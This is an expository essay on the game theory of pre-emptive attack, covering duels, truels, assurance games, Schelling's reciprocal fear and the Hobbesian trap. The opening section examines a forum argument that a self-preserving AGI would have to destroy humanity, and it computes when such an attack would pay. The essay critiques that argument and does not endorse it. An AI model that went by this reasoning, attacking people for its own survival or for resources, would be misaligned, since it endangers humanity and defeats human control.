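Ahrenbach's forum post *More Thoughts on the Human-AGI War* makes a much stronger claim, that an AGI that wants to survive would have to destroy humanity. Ahrenbach imagines an AGI with a filter that blocks actions harmful to humanity, but only with high probability. Humans therefore can't be sure that the AGI won't destroy them, and the AGI, knowing this, expects people who want to survive to destroy it first. Each side can wait or destroy, and Ahrenbach finds an equilibrium in which whoever moves first destroys the other. Ahrenbach concludes that self-preservation requires the AGI to play this equilibrium.

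The conclusion does not follow, because an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to be a best response only if the other players follow the same equilibrium. An AGI that expects humans to attack may have reason to attack them, but if it expects them to wait, survival alone gives it no reason to attack. Like Ahrenbach's players, the duellists above want only to survive, and their game has a peaceful equilibrium as well as a violent one. To show that a player must attack, one would have to prove either that attacking is better whatever the other side does, or that the violent equilibrium is the only one and the players can be relied on to reach it. In the discussion that followed, Ahrenbach agreed that a proof of uniqueness would strengthen the argument.

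The same premises support a better argument. If the filter can fail, humans are in the position of a duellist whose rival shoots with some small probability in every round. Without retaliation, humans' best response is to shoot, and the AGI's best response is then to shoot too. The argument is valid but assumes that attacking has no other downside, that a failed attack makes nothing worse, that the danger never fades, and that neither side can reduce it in any other way. If one of these assumptions is false, peace may be better for both. For instance, with the less accurate retaliating duellists and γ = 0.9, an attack would not be justified if the filter failed in fewer than 6% of rounds.

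Ahrenbach accepts that an assurance of mutual destruction, like the one between nuclear powers, would change the game, but expects an AGI to gain a decisive advantage unless people build in such an assurance beforehand. Such an advantage makes attacking safer but also less necessary. Suppose the AGI hits 99% of the time and humans 1%, with γ = 0.9. Even if humans shot in every round, the AGI would get 0.92 by holding and 0.99 by shooting. If humans shot in only 1% of rounds, it would get 0.9991 by holding and 0.9999 by shooting. An AGI that strong would have little to fear from humans, so a strong motive to destroy them would have to come from something other than safety, such as the resources humans use.

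The argument also depends on why the system wants to survive. A system whose final goal was to protect people would defeat that goal by killing them to save itself. Ahrenbach concedes that such a goal would override self-preservation, but thinks the motive to attack would persist in a system whose goals were imperfectly aligned with human goals.

Ahrenbach advises against building such a system, and the advice holds even if attack is not compulsory. If one equilibrium would be catastrophic and nobody can tell which one the players will reach, that may be reason enough to stay out of the game.

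### Players who rank survival above everything else

A strong preference for survival still allows trade-offs. Anyone who drives to a restaurant accepts a small risk of death for a meal. A player with an absolute preference for survival would compare its options by the chance of survival alone, and consider everything else only to break a tie. It would not accept an extra one-in-a-billion risk of death for any amount of wealth.

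A single number can't represent the preferences of a player who puts survival before everything else, because no finite payoff for survival would outweigh every gain at every level of risk. Representing them takes a list of numbers, with survival compared first. Nash's existence theorem does not cover such players. Fishburn shows in *On the Foundations of Game Theory* that with these preferences even a finite two-person zero-sum game may have no equilibrium.

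A hiding game shows that an equilibrium may not exist. A fugitive hides in a warm cabin or a cold one, and a hunter who wants to kill the fugitive can search only one of them. If the hunter is more likely to search one cabin, the fugitive will choose the other, and the hunter would do better to search there. If the hunter is equally likely to search either, the fugitive always chooses the warm cabin because the chance of survival is the same in both. But then the hunter should always search the warm cabin. An ordinary fugitive would accept slightly more risk for warmth, so there would be an equilibrium in which the hunter searched the warm cabin slightly more often than the cold one.

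In the duel without retaliation, a player that puts survival before all its other goals will shoot first if there is any chance that its rival will shoot, however much trade it loses by doing so. If it is certain that its rival will never shoot, shooting doesn't change its chance of survival, so it decides based on its other goals. It will then spare a useful trading partner and may shoot a rival whose property it wants.

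Retaliation changes this, because shooting now also carries a risk of death. If both players hit half the time, a player who shoots at a peaceful rival misses half the time and then dies in two thirds of the fights that follow, so its risk of death is one third. It should therefore hold fire if it thinks doing so carries a lower risk over the whole future. At 99% accuracy, the risk from shooting is about 1%. A gain from killing would not change the decision, because a player who puts survival first will not accept extra risk for any gain.

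A rival with the same small chance of firing unprovoked in every round, forever, is certain to attack eventually, so a player who cared only about surviving forever would shoot first. If the chance started at 10% and halved every round, the probability of the rival ever attacking would be less than 20%. With hit probabilities of one half, the player's risk of death from holding fire would then be below 17%, so the player would not shoot first.

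## Three or more players and the choice of whom to attack

A fight among three players is called a truel, a name the economist Martin Shubik gave in the 1960s to an older puzzle. Each player has to decide whom to attack as well as whether to attack. Killing one rival doesn't make a player safe, as it would in a duel, because the other rival is still alive and may now have nobody else to shoot at. The best choice may be to let the other two fight.

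### Why the weakest player misses on purpose

Suppose Alice hits her target one time in three, Bob two times in three, and Charles every time. They take turns shooting in that order until one is left. Everyone knows the hit rates, each wants only to be the survivor, and a player may miss on purpose. Flitney and Abbott work through this case in *Quantum two and three person duels* before turning to quantum versions of the game.

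To solve it, start with the duel that follows the first death. A player with hit rate x who shoots first against a player with hit rate y wins with probability

x / (x + y − xy),

because the first shot succeeds with probability x, and if both miss, they are back where they started. Against Bob, Alice therefore wins with probability 3/7 if she shoots first and 1/7 if he does. Against Charles, she wins with probability 1/3 if she shoots first and has no chance if he does.

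We can work backwards through the first round. If all three are alive on Charles's turn, he shoots Bob, because he would rather face Alice's next shot than Bob's. Bob can foresee this, so his only hope is to kill Charles first. So Bob and Charles will fire at each other whatever Alice does.

If Alice kills Bob, Charles kills her. If she kills Charles, Bob gets the first shot at her. If she misses, she gets the first shot at whichever of Bob and Charles survives. Her chance of surviving is (2/3)(3/7) + (1/3)(1/3) = 25/63 if she misses deliberately, and (1/3)(1/7) + (2/3)(25/63) = 59/189 if she fires at Charles. The table shows each player's chances for each of her options.

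| Alice's first shot | Alice survives | Bob survives | Charles survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate miss | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Aimed at Charles | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Aimed at Bob | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

Alice, the worst shot, should miss on purpose. She then has the best chance of survival, and the perfect shot has the worst. Her lead over Bob is narrow, and he would be the favourite if her hit rate were below about 0.325 instead of 0.333.

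### How the firing order changes the result

Charles does badly partly because he shoots last. If he and Bob swap places in the shooting order, he kills Bob before Bob has fired a shot. Alice should still miss on purpose, but Charles becomes the most likely to win. The same is true of Charles if a random draw among the survivors decides who shoots next.

| Firing order | Alice survives | Bob survives | Charles survives |
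|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Charles | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Alice, Charles, Bob | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Random | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

When the firing order is random, missing no longer guarantees Alice the first shot in the duel, so she does better to fire at Charles. Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, calculate the survival chances for every combination of targets when the hit rates are 1, 0.8 and 0.5. In the only equilibrium, each player fires at the stronger opponent, and the best shot survives 29% of the time, the middle player 35% and the weakest 36%. If they all picked targets at random, the figures would be 43%, 35% and 22%, so the equilibrium shifts 14 percentage points from the strongest player to the weakest.

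When the shooting order is random, the weakest player can be the favourite only if its hit rate is at least 41% of the best shooter's and the middle player is not too accurate. This follows from formulas in Toral and Amengual's companion paper, *Distribution of winners in truel games*.

For the fixed order in which the weakest shoots first and the strongest last, they reproduce a condition that the mathematician Marc Kilgour derived in 1975. If the strongest never misses, and the other two have hit rates b and c, with c the lower, the weakest should miss on purpose when

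(1 − c)(1 − b)² < b.

Missing on purpose is always better for the weakest player than firing at the strongest if the middle player's hit rate, b, is above 0.38. If the middle player is a poor shot, the weakest can't rely on it to kill the strongest and may have to try itself. With b = 0.3 and the weakest player's hit rate, c, at 0.2, firing at the strongest gives the weakest a survival chance of 0.285, and missing gives it 0.276. Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019, *Truels and strategies for survival*) ran simulations with a perfect best shot and found that the option to miss greatly widened the range of hit rates for which the weakest was the favourite.

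The weakest player can also do best when everyone shoots at once. *The simultaneous truel* (Kilgour, 1971) studies players who care only about their own survival and must choose a target in each round. In many cases there is a unique equilibrium, in which the poorest shot is the most likely to survive. Suppose the hit rates are 1/3, 2/3 and 0.9. In equilibrium the two weaker players fire at the strongest and the strongest fires at the middle player, so nobody fires at the weakest until one of the others is dead. The weakest survives 73% of the time, the strongest 13% and the middle player 5%, and nobody survives in the remaining 9%.

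If weakness can be an advantage, players may choose to be weak. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* studies a version of the random-order truel in which the players first pick their hit rates, one after another. The first picks 0.5, the second picks 1 and the third picks slightly less than 0.5. Their chances of winning are 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12, so the player with the worst weapon again does best. If the players instead shoot in a fixed order, from least to most accurate, they pick about 0.20, 0.47 and 1, and the player who never misses wins most often, with a chance of 0.42.

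Weakness may not help on average, even where it helps against particular opponents. Toral and Amengual imagine a tournament of three-player games among players whose hit rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With a random firing order, the most accurate players win most often. If the weakest player in each game shoots first and the strongest last, players who hit about 57% of the time win most often.

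### An equilibrium in which the strongest does best

*Truel in the Sun* (2020), an account of work by Kilgour and the political scientist Steven Brams, reports that they regard the best shooter's weak position as one of the more robust findings about truels. But this finding depends partly on the players' strategies. If players can react to who fired at whom in earlier rounds, the same truel can have one equilibrium that favours the weakest shooter and another that favours the strongest.

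Suppose Bob now hits 90% of the time and shoots first, Charles never misses and shoots second, and Alice hits 80% of the time and shoots third. Three deliberate misses in a row end the game, and nobody wins anything. In one equilibrium, Bob and Charles fire at each other, as before. Alice survives 81% of the time and Charles only 2%.

In another equilibrium, Bob and Charles both miss on purpose. Alice now has to fire at someone, because a third miss would leave her with nothing. She aims at Bob 82% of the time and at Charles 18%. If she misses Bob, he will sometimes fire at Charles on his next turn, which could give her the first shot in a duel. If she misses Charles, Bob will hold fire again. This makes it worthwhile for her to aim at Bob, even though Charles will kill her if she kills Bob. Charles survives 75% of the time and Alice 8%. Bob survives 17% of the time in both equilibria.

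With the same hit rates and rules, Charles's chance can be either 2% or 75%, depending on whether the two stronger players expect each other to fire or to hold. The outcome of the assurance game depends on the players' expectations in the same way.

### Why the three players cannot all hold fire

In these truels only a sole survivor wins, so somebody has to shoot. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, allow any number of players to survive. Their players never miss and have three goals, in strict order of priority: to survive, to have as few surviving opponents as possible, and, if exactly one opponent survives, for it to be the one they prefer.

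In all of these truels, which have a fixed number of rounds, it is never an equilibrium for everyone to hold fire. If there is one round and all three players shoot at the same time, a player who expects the other two to hold fire can kill one of them without risk and face one opponent instead of two. If there are several rounds, the players have the same reason to shoot in the last one. No player will survive that round in an equilibrium of the whole game, so none of them has a reason to wait for it. Everyone dies in equilibrium, for example when the first player shoots the second, the second shoots the third and the third shoots the first.

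If the players take turns over more than one round, exactly one always survives, and all the shooting takes place in the first two rounds. Who survives depends on which opponent each player dislikes more and sometimes on the number of rounds. Suppose the first player dislikes the second more, the second dislikes the third more, and the third dislikes the first more. Then the first player survives if the number of rounds is odd, and the third survives if it is even. In *Backward Induction is not Robust*, Kilgour and Brams use truels to show that such predictions can depend on whether the players know when the game will end.

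The players shoot in the last round because they want fewer opponents. If they cared only about survival, everyone could hold fire in equilibrium, as in the survival duel.

Removing the last round can also prevent killing. Flitney and Abbott's players prefer fewer survivors too, but if three perfect shots take turns with unlimited ammunition and no final round, all three survive. Nobody wants to kill first, because the remaining player would then shoot the killer. If each has only one bullet, the first player should usually miss on purpose. The second player then shoots the third, the only opponent who still has a bullet. Bossert and colleagues identify an exception. If the second and third players would each rather see the first player dead than the other, the first player dies whatever it does.

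### Alliances against a third player

A Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by acting alone, but two players might agree to attack the third. Cooperative game theory deals with players who can make binding agreements. One of its main concepts is the core, the set of outcomes where no group of players could make all its members better off by acting together.

Bossert and colleagues find that the survival of all three players is in the core if they shoot simultaneously. Two players who plan to kill the third cannot be sure that both will gain, because the third can shoot one of them at the same moment. If the players take turns, the first can kill the third before the third can shoot back, while the second holds fire. The first and second are then both alive, and each has one opponent instead of two, so the survival of all three is not in the core.

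The core is a doubtful guide to players with no authority above them, because it assumes that someone will enforce the agreement. Bossert and colleagues reply that an agreement to hold fire may be plausible even without enforcement if the players can communicate and the game has several rounds. A player who broke the agreement alone would kill one rival and then die in a duel with the other, so it would do no better than in the equilibrium where everyone dies. But the prospect of a duel does not deter an attack in the last round, because no duel follows.

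An alliance also depends on its members keeping their promises after their common target is dead. In the classic truel, Bob would like Alice to fire at Charles instead of missing on purpose. That would raise Bob's chance of survival from 38% to 54% but lower Alice's from 40% to 31%, so Bob has to offer her something. Suppose he promises that if she kills Charles, he will miss once on purpose so that she shoots first in their duel. If he keeps his word, her chance rises to 41% and his to 44%, and both are better off than without a pact.

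Once Charles is dead, however, Bob wins with probability 6/7 if he fires at once and only 4/7 if he keeps his promise. Alice can foresee this, so she refuses the deal and misses on purpose. Both would accept the deal if Bob could be trusted to keep it. This is a commitment problem, which can also prevent two enemies from reaching a settlement.

### More than three players

The most accurate player attracts more fire when more players join. Amengual and Toral simulated fights with a random firing order in which everyone aims at the strongest opponent. Adding players lowered the most accurate player's chance of survival, and in four-player fights the most accurate players were the most likely to die first.

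Nash's theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium in a fight that can go on forever. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias (2024) prove in *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* that an equilibrium in stationary strategies exists for any number of players if they shoot in a fixed order and each has to fire at someone. Some related truels have no equilibrium in stationary strategies, including some in which a player's prospects in the final duel do not depend on its hit rate.

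A puzzle in *King of the Hill* (2016) isolates the danger that attacking leaves the attacker exposed. A line of lions finds a sleeping lamb. The first lion may eat the lamb, but the second may then eat the first, the third may then eat the second, and so on. Each lion most wants to eat and survive, would rather go hungry than be eaten, and knows that the others reason the same way.

A single lion eats the lamb. With two lions, the first leaves the lamb alone, because if it ate, the second could safely eat it. With three, the first can eat the lamb, because the second would then face the same threat from the third and hold back. The lamb is therefore eaten exactly when the number of lions is odd. An analyst who overlooked the last lion in the line would predict the opposite outcome.

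## Why fear of attack can lead to attack

In the assurance version of the running example, where war destroys half of the resource (d = 0.5), peace and mutual attack are both equilibria. Both players prefer peace, but a player who expects an attack does better by attacking, so fear alone can start a war that neither wants.

### How much fear is enough

The probability of attack in this game's mixed equilibrium, 0.4, is also a threshold of fear: a player who puts the chance of being attacked above 40% does better to attack. The threshold depends on what attacking costs against a rival who holds (P − W, here 0.10) and what it gains against a rival who attacks (M − S, here 0.15). In general, it is

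q* = (P − W) / [(P − W) + (M − S)].

A player who thinks peace more likely than not, but puts the chance of attack at 45%, should therefore attack.

The threshold rises steeply as war becomes more destructive. With f = 0.8, a 10% chance of being attacked is enough to justify attacking if war destroys 40% of the resource. The chance must be at least 60% if war destroys 60%, and at least 85% if war destroys 80%.

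In 1988, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two standards for choosing between equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. Peace payoff-dominates mutual attack here because it gives each player 0.50 rather than 0.25. Risk dominance depends on what each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses is risk dominant. The product is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 for peace and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 for mutual attack, so mutual attack is risk dominant. When the players have the same payoffs, the risk-dominant strategy is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either strategy.

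With f = 0.8, the two standards give different results when war destroys between 37.5% and about 54.5% of the resource. Below that range, attacking is the dominant strategy, and above it, peace meets both standards.

Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, which would favour peace. But *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) points out that Harsanyi and Selten had to build this priority into their concept of rationality because they doubted that free communication would lead players to the better equilibrium. Harsanyi later argued against simply assuming payoff dominance.

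### What the players must know about each other

If each player is rational and knows what the other will do, each chooses a best response to the other's actual move, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) start from this observation and ask what conditions are enough for equilibrium when the players don't know each other's moves. They treat a mixed strategy as one player's uncertainty about the other's move, so neither player has to choose at random.

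In a two-player game, the players' beliefs about each other provably form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows both players' payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other believes about the coming moves. Here, to "know" something means to give it probability 1.

Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B will attack. That is below the threshold of 40%, so A will hold. If B knows what A believes and that A is rational, B can work out that A will hold, so B will hold too. But A can work this out as well, so A can't keep believing that B might attack. The players' beliefs are consistent with this reasoning only if both are certain of peace, both are certain of attack, or each thinks there is exactly a 40% chance that the other will attack.

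With three or more players, the conditions are stricter. The players' beliefs must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Any differences between their beliefs must come only from differences in their information. Aumann and Brandenburger note that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident.

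Rational players can reach an outcome that is not an equilibrium if they misjudge each other's beliefs. If A thinks B has a 50% chance of attacking and B thinks A has a 10% chance, A attacks and B holds. A gets 0.40 and B gets 0.10, although both understood the payoffs and would have preferred peace.

The belief that war is coming can also cause war. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) retells the Greek historian Thucydides' account of how the Peloponnesian War began. Envoys from Corcyra persuaded Athens to intervene against Corinth, an ally of Sparta, by arguing that war with Sparta was coming anyway. Corinthian envoys meanwhile rebuked the Spartans for waiting to be invaded. The war began after each side had come to expect it and wanted to move first.

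### Why a promise to hold may tell the other player nothing

Promising to hold may not prevent an attack, even though peace is an equilibrium and a player who believes the others' promises has good reason to hold too. Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that such a promise carries no information if a player who intends to break it would also make it.

In the assurance version of the running example, a player gets more if the other holds, whether it plans to hold or attack itself. It will therefore promise to hold if that might persuade the other to hold. The listener learns only that the speaker wants it to hold, which was already clear from the payoffs.

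Clark and colleagues report that the economist Joseph Farrell found the argument compelling if players choose their move before their message, but less clear if they choose the message first. In the second case, a player who has promised to hold, and expects the other to believe it, does best to keep the promise. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, after both players had announced the cooperative choice, more than 96% of choices were cooperative in a game without Aumann's feature, but fewer than half were in a game with it.

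### Schelling's burglar

So far, the players have known each other's payoffs. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a RAND paper, Thomas Schelling asked whether, when each side has some small reason to doubt the other, a slight risk of attack could grow through fear of the other's fear until rational players attacked.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on. Each step of this reasoning seems to add a reason to shoot first.

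One way to model this is to assign a probability to each step and combine them. Schelling rejects this approach because the model doesn't generate the probabilities. A player would have to guess each one separately, and could continue the series only as far as time and stamina allowed.

Schelling therefore gives each player a single probability of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, accident or a hidden liking for war. Both players know both probabilities. Each player gets 1 from peace, h from attacking alone, 0 if both attack, and −h if only the other attacks. If h is below 1, peace is the best outcome for both, and he assumes that they will choose it unless one of them has a reason to pre-empt. With these payoffs, the threshold formula above gives 1 − h, so a player should attack only if the other's probability of attacking when it should not is greater than 1 −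 h.

With h = 0.5, fear doesn't add to the risk of war if each player has a 20% chance of attacking. If one player's chance is 80%, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first foresees this and attacks too, which makes war certain. Fear never raises the risk only part of the way, because if neither chance is high enough to justify a pre-emptive attack, each player can see that the other has no reason to make one.

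A player may gain by giving up some of its ability to surprise the other, if the other can see that it has done so. A state that fears an irrational rival is tempted to attack partly because a surprise attack would give it an advantage, and the rival knows this. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy one for them, because otherwise they can't do business.

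Fear can grow gradually if people react to it nervously instead of making a deliberate choice. Suppose the householder and the burglar each shoot with a probability of 5% plus half the other's probability of shooting. Each then shoots with probability 10%, twice the original risk. If they add nine tenths of the other's probability instead of half, each shoots with probability 50%.

A calculating player can produce the same effect through an imperfect warning system. Such a system can miss an attacking aircraft or mistake a seagull for one, and for a given budget, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. A state that fears attack will accept more false alarms to be surer of detecting a real attack. This makes it more likely to launch by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to make its own system more sensitive. Both states end up with more sensitive systems than they would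 choose if they decided jointly.

An agreement to make the warning systems less sensitive would help both sides but be hard to check, because sensitivity depends partly on how long officers will wait to be sure an attack is real. Schelling suggests that both sides could instead spend more on reliable warning, and that the richer side could even pay to improve the other's system.

### How a small risk can spread to everyone

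Schelling's players know exactly how likely each is to attack without provocation, and otherwise know each other's payoffs. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) instead model two states that decide at the same time whether to build new weapons, each knowing its own cost of doing so but only the range of costs the other might have. Baliga and Sjöström note that the same choice can represent whether to start a war.

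The running example works the same way if attacking lowers each player's payoff by a private amount k, which could reflect moral reluctance or opposition at home. For a player who would enjoy the prestige of conquest, k is negative. The threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.4 + 4k, so a k of 0.05 raises it to 0.6. A player whose threshold is below 0 attacks even a rival who is certain to hold, while one whose threshold is above 1 holds even if it is certain of being attacked.

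Suppose first that thresholds range evenly from −0.1 to 0.8. The players with negative thresholds, 11% of the total, attack unprovoked. Knowing this, players with thresholds below 11% attack too, which brings the share of attackers to 23%. Players with thresholds up to 23% then have a reason to attack, and so on. The table compares this population with one whose thresholds range evenly from −0.1 to 1.5.

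| Round of reasoning | Share attacking, thresholds −0.1 to 0.8 | Share attacking, thresholds −0.1 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 6% |
| 2 | 23% | 10% |
| 3 | 37% | 13% |
| 4 | 52% | 14% |
| 5 | 69% | 15% |
| 6 | 88% | 16% |
| 7 | 100% | 16% |
| Limit | 100% | 17% |

When the highest threshold is 0.8, the only equilibrium is for every player to attack, although 89% of them would hold if they were sure the other player would too. Private information removes the peaceful equilibrium. When thresholds go up to 1.5, almost a third of players would hold even if they were certain to be attacked. This stops the spiral before everyone attacks, but fear still raises the share of attackers from 6% to 17%.

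The aggressive minority can be much smaller. If thresholds range evenly from −0.001 to 0.8, only about one player in 800 attacks unprovoked, but the spiral still reaches everyone after about two dozen rounds. Baliga and Sjöström prove more generally that when a "multiplier condition" holds, everyone acts aggressively even if unprovoked attackers are extremely rare. In terms of thresholds, the condition is that for every probability q, at least a share q of players would attack if they thought the other player would attack with probability q.

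The condition fails if most players have similar thresholds well above zero. If nearly everyone's threshold is close to 0.4, for example, a few aggressive players frighten hardly anyone else into attacking, and most players still hold. The spiral therefore requires both players to be quite unsure how willing the other is to attack. If instead everyone knows that B's threshold is 0.4, and A has only an 11% chance of being an unprovoked attacker, B can safely hold, and most versions of A can then hold too.

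The argument also requires players to reason through many rounds. In the first column of the table, a player with no private cost or benefit, and so a threshold of 0.4, joins the attack only in the fifth round. A government that thought only two rounds ahead would expect a 23% chance of attack and would hold. The longer the chain of reasoning needed to make attack the only equilibrium, the less reliable the argument is for predicting what real governments will do.

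Baliga and Sjöström call the spiral the Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes argued that because some people take pleasure in conquest, others who would gladly live within modest bounds must also invade to increase their power, or they will not survive.

### When talk restores peace

Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can sometimes stop such a spiral, even if a promise to hold tells the other player nothing, because players differ in how much they gain from knowing what the other will do. An unprovoked attacker will attack whatever it learns, while a player with a middling threshold would rather match the other's move and so gains the most from certainty.

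In their equilibrium, each player announces either "Hawk" or "Dove" before choosing a move. The most aggressive players say Dove, hoping to catch the other off guard. The most peaceful players say Dove too, and mean it. Only players in a narrow band between them say Hawk. The moves then depend on the messages:

- If both say Hawk, both hold, because the message shows that neither is an unprovoked attacker.
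- If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both attack.
- If both say Dove, the peaceful players hold and the aggressive ones attack.

Saying Dove gives a player the best chance that the other will hold, but the other might still attack, whereas saying Hawk leads to more fights but makes the outcome certain. Players in the middle band prefer certainty, so they say Hawk. A peaceful player who hears Dove then has fewer borderline players to worry about, and the spiral of fear can't spread to the remaining players.

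In one numerical example, a player who holds while the other attacks loses 1. Attacking lowers a player's payoff by an amount only that player knows, spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, and an attacker gains 0.001 if the other holds. About one player in 800 would attack even if sure the other would hold, but without talk everyone attacks. With talk, about 92% of players are peaceful, 6% are insincere doves and 2% say Hawk, so both players hold in about 85% of encounters.

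Talk can't be relied on, however, because there is always another equilibrium in which everybody ignores the messages. The equilibrium with informative talk also exists only if players gain little from catching each other off guard. In the running example, a lone attacker gets 0.15 more than a player in a mutual attack. If thresholds range from −0.1 to 0.8, no division of the players into these groups gives each group a reason to send its message. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that their results on communication don't apply to the outbreak of war if the players see a large advantage in moving first. Their remedy therefore suits an arms race better than a surprise attack.

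They find examples of sincere and insincere doves in past naval negotiations. In 1912 Britain tried to head off a battleship race with Germany, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but the Germans took a hard line. In 1935 Hitler signed a naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British, and he later renounced it. At the time of the agreement, the British could not tell whether he was sincere, and they judged that trusting him was worth the risk.

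Public messages from a third party can make attacks more likely. Baliga and Sjöström add to the model an extremist in country A who wants A's leader to attack and knows how willing that leader is to do so. The extremist can only send a public message, such as a provocative visit to a disputed holy site. But a provocation makes B's leader more likely to attack, and A's leader foresees this and attacks too.

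Both leaders would be better off if they ignored the extremist, but neither gains by doing so while the other responds. The extremist's silence doesn't help either, because B may take it as a sign that A's leader is already set on attack. The extremist provokes only when A's leader is open to persuasion.

### When the players see slightly different things

Fear can also spread when both players face the same circumstances but measure them imperfectly. In 1993, the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that giving each player its own small error in observing the true payoffs can leave only one equilibrium. Game theorists call models of this type global games.

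Suppose that two states with f = 0.8 each estimate how much of the resource war would destroy, and that both estimates are accurate to within one percentage point. A state whose estimate is below 37.5% attacks, because attack is then dominant. A state whose estimate is just above 37.5% thinks the other's estimate may well be below 37.5%, so it attacks too. A state with a slightly higher estimate then has a reason to attack, and the same argument repeats for still higher estimates.

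This process stops when the estimated destruction from war is about 54.5%. At that cutoff, attacking and holding are equally good for a state that thinks the other is 50% likely to attack. A state at the cutoff does assign that probability, because it thinks the other's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher. With a 50% chance of being attacked, a state does better to attack if its estimate is below the cutoff and to hold if it is above. The cutoff is therefore also the point where mutual attack stops being risk dominant. Two states may both be certain that war would destroy about half of everything, and that peace would be an equilibrium if they shared exact information, yet they attack when their estimates differ slightly. Above the cutoff, peace can survive, though mutual attack is still an equilibrium.

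The cutoff stays the same however small the noise is. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, by contrast, each player's private cost is unrelated to the other's, the spiral occurs only if the range of possible costs is wide, and risk dominance plays no part.

### Weapons, unequal strength and outside intervention

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) uses a global game to study surprise attacks between two groups. In each period, both groups enjoy the benefits of peace if they hold, but either can end the peace by attacking. The paper distinguishes a predatory motive, the gain from attacking a rival who holds (W − P, where P is the value of lasting peace), from a pre-emptive motive, the gain from attacking a rival who attacks (M − S).

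With exact, shared information, only the predatory motive decides whether peace can be an equilibrium. With slightly different information, both motives matter. Peace can then survive only if neither group gains by attacking a peaceful rival and

(P − W) for A × (P − W) for B > (M − S) for A × (M − S) for B.

This is the condition for peace to be risk dominant. The assurance version of the running example fails it, since 0.01 is less than 0.0225.

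More weapons make every kind of war worse, which reduces the predatory motive. But they can hurt the victim of a surprise attack most, which strengthens the pre-emptive motive. In the following illustration, peace is always worth 0.50 to each group.

| Weapons | W | M | S | P − W | M − S | Can peace survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.05 | Yes |
| More | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | No |
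| Extremely destructive | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.01 | Yes |

When players go from having few weapons to having more, all three payoffs from war fall, yet peace becomes impossible because holding fire is now so dangerous. When weapons are extremely destructive, war is ruinous whoever starts it, so players gain little by attacking first.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel offer this as a way to reconcile two common views, that nuclear weapons helped prevent direct war between the superpowers and that semi-automatic weapons fuel civil wars in Africa. The model is consistent with both, but they don't test it against data. The result for nuclear weapons also assumes that a surprise attack can't disarm the victim. If it could, S would be far below M, and the pre-emptive motive would return.

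Unequal strength can help to keep the peace for a similar reason. In the running example with d = 0.5, one player might be so strong that it wins with probability 0.97 if it attacks alone, 0.95 if both attack and 0.93 if the weaker player attacks alone. Attacking first hardly changes either player's chances, so each gains only 0.01 by attacking a rival who attacks. The strong player would lose 0.015 by breaking the peace, and the weak one would lose 0.465. The product of these losses is about 0.007, far above the product of the gains, 0.0001, so peace can survive between these players although it can't between equals.

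Peace still requires that the weaker player be able to make war destructive enough to deter an attack. If war destroyed 45% of the resource instead of 50%, the strong player would expect 0.53 from attacking alone, more than the 0.50 it has in peace, and would attack. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that attempts to make hostile groups equally strong may be misguided, but that a complete monopoly of force is also dangerous.

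They apply the same reasoning to peacekeepers who arrive late. A promise to intervene after fighting starts encourages predatory attacks, because an attacker can strike and then be spared a long conflict. But it also makes holding less risky, because intervention rescues the victim. The promise helps most in wars where the side that suffers the first blow keeps falling further behind. If the victim can recover and hit back, a late intervention may do more harm than good.

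### When fear prevents attack

In chicken, fear of being attacked instead makes a player less willing to attack. With the payoffs used earlier for this game, a player should attack if it thinks the chance of being attacked is below 56%, and hold if it thinks the chance is higher.

A higher chance of being attacked makes attacking more attractive relative to holding if the sum (P − W) + (M − S) is positive, and less attractive if it is negative. In the running example, the sum equals the share that a one-sided war destroys minus half the share that a mutual war destroys. Fear therefore encourages attack as long as a mutual war destroys less than twice as much as a one-sided war. In the chicken example, a mutual war destroys 90% instead of 20%, so fear discourages attack.

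Economists call moves strategic complements when aggression by one side makes aggression more attractive to the other, and strategic substitutes when it makes aggression less attractive. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) derives both cases from a dispute over territory. Each side can leave the existing division alone or send its army to occupy a larger share. If only one side sends its army, the other can concede or fight, and if both do, there is war.

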